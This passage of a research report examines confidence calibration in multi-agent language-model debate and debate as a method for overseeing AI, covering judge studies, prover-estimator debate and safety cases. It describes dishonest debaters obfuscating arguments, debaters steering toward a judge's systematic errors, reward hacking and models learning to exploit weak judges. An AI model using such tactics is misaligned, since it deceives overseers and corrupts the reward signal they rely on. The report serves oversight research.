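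The merged confidence improved discrimination on all five tasks, but it did not have the lowest ECE. A single agent's recalibrated token probabilities after plain debate had an average ECE of about 0.03, compared with 0.055 for the merged and discounted confidence. However, the single agent's confidence contained less information about which answers were right, and its average Brier score was worse, at 0.221 compared with 0.206.

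All of these gains are relative to one agent, or to a debate from which the system takes one agent's answer. To measure how much the debate contributed, Elahi and colleagues compared their full method with merging the two agents' first answers by the same formula, without a debate. With token probabilities, the full method's median advantage was 0.08 points of AUARC and zero in Brier score, and neither result was statistically significant. With stated confidence, the advantage was significant but small, at 0.45 points of AUARC and 0.0005 in Brier score.

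Pooling two independent answers achieved nearly as much as the full method, with half as many answers to generate. These figures do not support Elahi and colleagues' description of merging without debate as substantially less effective. Under the rule in *PACE*, debate gets no credit for a gain if a pool that takes less compute does about as well, so almost all of the gain here should be credited to merging.

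How one merges the answers does matter. A weighted vote between the same two first answers scored a median of 4.6 AUARC points lower than the full method, probably because the vote divides confidence only among answers that at least one agent gave. When both agents agree, their answer gets 100% confidence however unsure they were. Adding log-odds gives a higher confidence when two agents agree with high confidence than when they agree with low confidence.

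### Keeping the first votes

The simplest remedy is to estimate confidence from the independent answers that begin every debate, even if the final answer comes from the debate itself. This needs no new procedure, since the system only has to record those answers. Lorenz and Fritz gave similar advice for Delphi panels of models.

The debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, described earlier, give an idea of what this could achieve. Their final vote share was nearly useless for finding errors, but the first votes still help. About 95% of the final answers were right when the models had agreed from the start, and the published totals imply about 72% when they had not. The first two columns below repeat the earlier estimates, and the third pairs the debated answers with the first votes:

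| | First answer, first vote share | Debated answer, final vote share | Debated answer, first vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Brier score after ideal recalibration | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.120 |

The method in the last column keeps debate's accuracy gain and most of the discrimination that debate would otherwise lose. It also has the best Brier score and needs no extra computation.

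Other evidence supports this. In Elahi and colleagues' test, merging first answers did almost as well as merging debated ones, and Lin and Hooi's confidence scores identified the right agent more often before the debate than after it. But both tests are indirect, and in the 20-agent study, a corrector that already had detailed data on the debate improved little when it was also given data on the agents' independent answers.

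A system using this remedy has to track which answer the first votes supported. If three of five agents begin with answer A but the panel unanimously settles on B, the initial share of 0.6 is the support for A, which the panel has dropped. The system should record that B started with at most two votes, and look up how often debated answers with that much initial support have been right on questions with known answers.

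First votes can also be a poor guide to confidence. If independent samples agree more than their accuracy justifies, as GPT-4.1's did on graduate-level science questions, recording their votes before a debate preserves that overconfidence. First votes can also lead to underconfidence when discussion adds real information. On the logic puzzles described earlier, teams became so much more accurate that a confidence fitted to their first answers would have been far too low for their final ones. In both cases, the first votes need to be recalibrated against the accuracy of debated answers to the same kind of question.

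## What this means for oversight by debate

Debate is also a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei set out the idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Training rewards the models for winning. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so that honesty is the best way to win.

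The judge does not need to know everything the debaters know. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. An opposing model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the program uses. A human judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

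### What carries over from panels that seek agreement

The panels described so far look for an answer together, and their members can change sides. Judged debate usually assigns the sides, so the debaters never agree. The judge's confidence is therefore the one that matters. A vote share among the debaters would be meaningless, and their stated confidence is no better a guide because both sides tend to expect to win.

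Assigning debaters opposite sides stops them from conforming to each other, but it doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose a judge thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the opponent refutes 80% of false claims and no true ones. If the opponent doesn't refute the claim, the judge's confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If the opponent refutes only 40% of false claims, it should rise to 63%. To be calibrated, the judge therefore has to know how often the opponent catches errors of that kind. When both debaters are copies of one model, the opponent might almost never refute a claim based on one of the model's misconceptions. This is an inference from the earlier evidence on shared errors, not a result from judged debates.

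### How well calibrated judges are

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters were either people, mostly from a university debating team, or GPT-4, and could show the judge short quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges gave a probability for each answer after every round.

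| | Judgments | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 as the one adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Debate between people gave the best accuracy and calibration, while debate between copies of GPT-4 did about as well as a single GPT-4 adviser. Some of the measured ECE is noise because there were so few judgments. If confidences were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have a measured ECE of about 0.06 on 154 debates and 0.07 on 96 consultancies.

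Judges of human debates were underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. These confident mistakes hurt their scores, which were the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the right answer, minus a small penalty for long sessions. Without that penalty, judges averaged roughly −0.8 after debate and slightly below −1 after consultancy with people. They would have scored better by always reporting their average accuracy as their confidence, which would have given −0.63 after debate (at 84%) and −0.83 after consultancy (at 74%).

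They also had help that many supervisors would lack. They learned the right answer after each session and competed on a leaderboard that rewarded honest probabilities, much like the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people who already held mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it, with GPT-4o as debater or adviser. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy with a single adviser. Their Brier scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so judges in consultancy did worse than someone who always answered 50%, which scores 0.25.

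Murphy's decomposition attributes 0.030 of that 0.104 difference to the uncertainty term, which is 0.210 at 70.1% accuracy and 0.240 at 60.0%. The other 0.074 came from judges giving better confidence estimates after debate. Even so, debate judges scored 0.231, worse than the 0.210 they would have earned by reporting 70% every time. They were most overconfident when their confidence exceeded 80%.

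Rahman and colleagues also report that debate shifted confidence toward the truth by about 15 points. Their measure adds confidence in right answers and subtracts confidence in wrong ones, so a judge can score higher by exaggerating. For example, a judge who is right 70% of the time and raises every confidence rating from 60 to 90 would gain 12 points without becoming more accurate.

A newer study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific developments, such as whether anyone has built exascale computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the single adviser. The first two rows below compare people before and after they saw a debate or questioned an adviser. In the third, people who had already read a debate discussed it in small groups, without having to agree.

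| | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after | Confidence after | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 58.2 | 57.6% | 67.9 | 16.9 → 10.3 |
| Questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 57.4 | 48.8% | 73.4 | 6.2 → 24.6 |
| Discussing a debate with other judges | 63.0% | 65.8 | 62.2% | 71.1 | 2.8 → 8.9 |

Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose only when people read a debate. Of the 92 judges who read a debate, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Of the 80 with one adviser, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The changes in the gap between confidence and accuracy are more informative than the size of the gap, because the confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident and people may not have treated it as a probability.

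With debate, the two model judges' accuracy moved in opposite directions, while their average confidence barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and its average confidence fell only from 86.0 to 84.7. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and its average confidence changed by less than a point.

### The baselines

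Most of these results compare debate with consultancy, using a single adviser who is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes this about several earlier experiments. Michael and colleagues chose this adviser as a worst case for ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model might learn to sound right. But this choice makes the baseline easy to beat, because a judge who always trusts the adviser is correct only 50% of the time, compared with 90% if the adviser were right that often. The poor calibration found after consultancy may therefore not apply to people using a mostly reliable model.

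Debate helps less when the judge can see all the evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both human and model judges who could not read the text under discussion, and the human judges reached 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested weaker model judges on a wider range of tasks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that study, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. Both results are about accuracy, so they don't show how debate affects calibration.

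*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer adviser that argued for its own answer to a programming or logic problem. A critic could agree or disagree with that answer, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, and had no effect for the other two.

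Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that did not benefit, had checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of those reached without a critic and 16–31% of those reached with one. This drop resembles the conformity seen in panels, although the judge's role is to evaluate arguments rather than to agree.

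Elasky and colleagues also made one of the few comparisons that used similar amounts of compute. On the programming problems, debate still did better than independent advice when a second adviser was added. But showing the judge only the critic's first statement worked as well as showing a full debate, and the two led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. The useful part was a single independent check, which is closer to pooling than to prolonged discussion. A stricter comparison would pool several independent verdicts from the judge, or several independent critiques, using as much compute as the debate.

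Carro and colleagues come closer to this report's main comparison by pooling verdicts from people who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three after the fact, from verdicts people gave before any discussion. The groups' majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the later votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, a difference of two groups. In the separate discussion groups, accuracy did not improve after discussion, but confidence rose by 5 points. No group rated its confidence a second time without a discussion, so part of that rise might have come from being asked again. The results favor letting people read a debate and then collecting their verdicts separately.

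Assigning models to opposing sides may not suit every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements together before a judge decided. Compared with debate, this did 6.3% better with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. An agreed argument may be easier for the weakest judge to follow, but if both models made the same error, neither would point it out.

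### When one debater must give probabilities

A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims that are hard to check, leaving the opponent sure that one is false but unable to tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A debater who claims it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. If the opponent has to pick the false assertion, they will usually pick the wrong one and lose.

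Their solution is prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the number is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a person's judgment settles a small question, and the prover receives

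reward = s × (y − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, y is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 otherwise, and s is +1 if the prover called p too low and −1 if it called p too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use the same rule at lower stakes, comparing each probability with what the estimator's next set of probabilities implies.

If subclaims given probability p are true a fraction a of the time, a prover who correctly says whether p is too high or too low earns an average reward equal to the calibration gap, which is the distance between a and p. Suppose exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each "no factor here" subclaim a probability of 90%, so a prover who picks a range blindly earns nothing on average. If it gave each one 99%, the prover could call any of them too high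 and earn 0.09 on average. The estimator can also defeat the dishonest argument without finding the flaw, by stating that one of the ten subclaims must be false, which puts the probability of the main claim at zero.

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover cannot find an error to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can meet this standard without vastly more computation than the prover if each claim splits into only a few subclaims.

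An honest prover also needs an argument that does not collapse when the subclaim probabilities change slightly. The paper measures this with a number ρ: if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. A conclusion that needs ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. A claim that most studies of a drug support it, when two thirds do, has a ρ of 4. (An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

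The formal guarantee requires a very accurate estimator. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/256. To guarantee that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly, the reward it can gain from the estimator's errors must be no more than about 1/25,600. The calibration errors measured in earlier sections were usually several percentage points or more. These figures are not directly comparable, because errors that the prover cannot detect do not count toward the limit. Training might also work under looser conditions than a worst-case proof requires. But if the estimator were as overconfident as language models usually are, the prover could easily gain reward from its errors.

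Judging by the reward rule, that penalty might also train the estimator to be calibrated, whereas ordinary debate gives agents no reason to be. Even if this works, the estimator would learn to match the human judgments in the last round, including any mistakes.

### Judge error in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer might use debate training to argue that a system is honest enough to deploy. It concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques." According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument depends on debate providing a trustworthy reward signal and on further assumptions about how training works.

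Judge errors affect training through that reward signal, and their pattern matters as much as their frequency. Suppose one judge makes random mistakes in 10% of all debates, and another is always wrong about one kind of claim that comes up in 10% of them. The honest debater still wins 90% of the time on every kind of question with the first judge. But a debater can win every time with the second judge by steering arguments toward the claims it gets wrong, and training is likely to produce that strategy. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris and others argued in 2026 that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

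A good average calibration score would not rule this out. The second judge could be well calibrated on the original mix of questions and then become badly overconfident as debaters learned to exploit the weakness. A safety case should therefore include tests of judges' calibration on debates from the trained models, repeated as those models improve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism, that alignment safety cases in general pay too little attention to managing risks throughout a system's life.

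### Deferring when confidence is low

A supervisor can accept a judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and 75.0% of the time when they reported at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, and the others were right about 56% of the time. The confident verdicts were therefore more accurate than the others, but less accurate than the judges believed. If a supervisor accepted them and experts answered the rest perfectly, about 7% of the final answers would still be wrong. A supervisor should test judges on debates with known answers, then choose a threshold above which their verdicts are accurate enough to accept.

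For panels of models, the earlier results suggest using the votes cast before debate to decide which cases a person should review. Nearly every panel can end unanimous after debate, so a rule that sent only split panels to a person might send almost none.

Relying on such a rule will become more tempting as agents produce more work than people can check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the concerns for groups of agents. When reviewers have little time, confidence scores must at least let them check the doubtful cases first, so discrimination matters more than a low ECE.

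### Agreement as assurance

A developer might cite agreement among several model reviewers as evidence that an output is safe. Carro and colleagues showed how a panel can produce that agreement. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs, showed them a debate, and had them discuss it in groups of three. When the group had to reach consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, while similar panels that voted without discussion were right 53.8% of the time.

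Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in more varied panels, which had seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas. The false beliefs were artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The study also did not test voting in varied panels.

These results suggest that a panel's agreement should be trusted only as far as similar agreement has been right before. A safety report that cites a unanimous panel would need to include the models' initial votes, cast before discussion, and how often unanimous verdicts were wrong on comparable cases. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a real deployment decision.

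### Rewarding debate outcomes

Training on judged debates has had some success. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training made judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in how they are scored, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training against a weaker model judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

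How much the judge's calibration matters depends on how debaters are rewarded. If only the verdict counts, a debater earns the same reward whether the judge is 60% or 99% sure. Michael and colleagues instead scored debaters on the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to their answer. Under that rule, a debater gains by making the judge more certain of their answer even when the verdict stays the same, so training could reward overstatement.

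Training on a panel's consensus raises a different problem, because the model learns to favor the majority answer even when it is wrong. In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, three copies of a small model debated a question for two rounds, and the majority answer was treated as correct without checking an answer key. The model was then trained to favor reasoning that led to that answer over reasoning that led to others. For Llama 8B on competition mathematics, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 22.9% to 46.0%, and that of the debating panel rose from 32.8% to 59.7%. Models also gave the same answer more often across repeated samples, by up to 27.6 points on GSM8K.

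Self-consistency uses that agreement to estimate how uncertain a model is, and this kind of training could make the estimate less reliable. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, where it appears in 80% of samples, and wrong on the other 30, where it appears in 50%. A low vote share then identifies every error. If training only makes the model give its most common answer more often, both figures might rise to 95%. Assuming the model never gives the right answer on the 30 hard questions, single-sample accuracy would rise from 56% to about 67%. But the vote would still be wrong on the same 30 questions, and the vote share would no longer distinguish them from the other 70.

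Samanta and colleagues' models probably learned more than this, because after training they also improved on kinds of questions they had not trained on. But we can't tell from the accuracy gains alone how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. Even the panel's gain could come partly from greater consistency, since when a model's answers vary a lot, a vote of three samples often misses its most common answer.

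A direct test would draw many samples per question before and after training, then compare how well vote share separates right answers from wrong ones. If vote share separates them less well after training, a developer could take the samples used to warn of likely errors from the model as it was before training. Those samples would show which questions the earlier model was uncertain about, though they could miss errors that training introduced.
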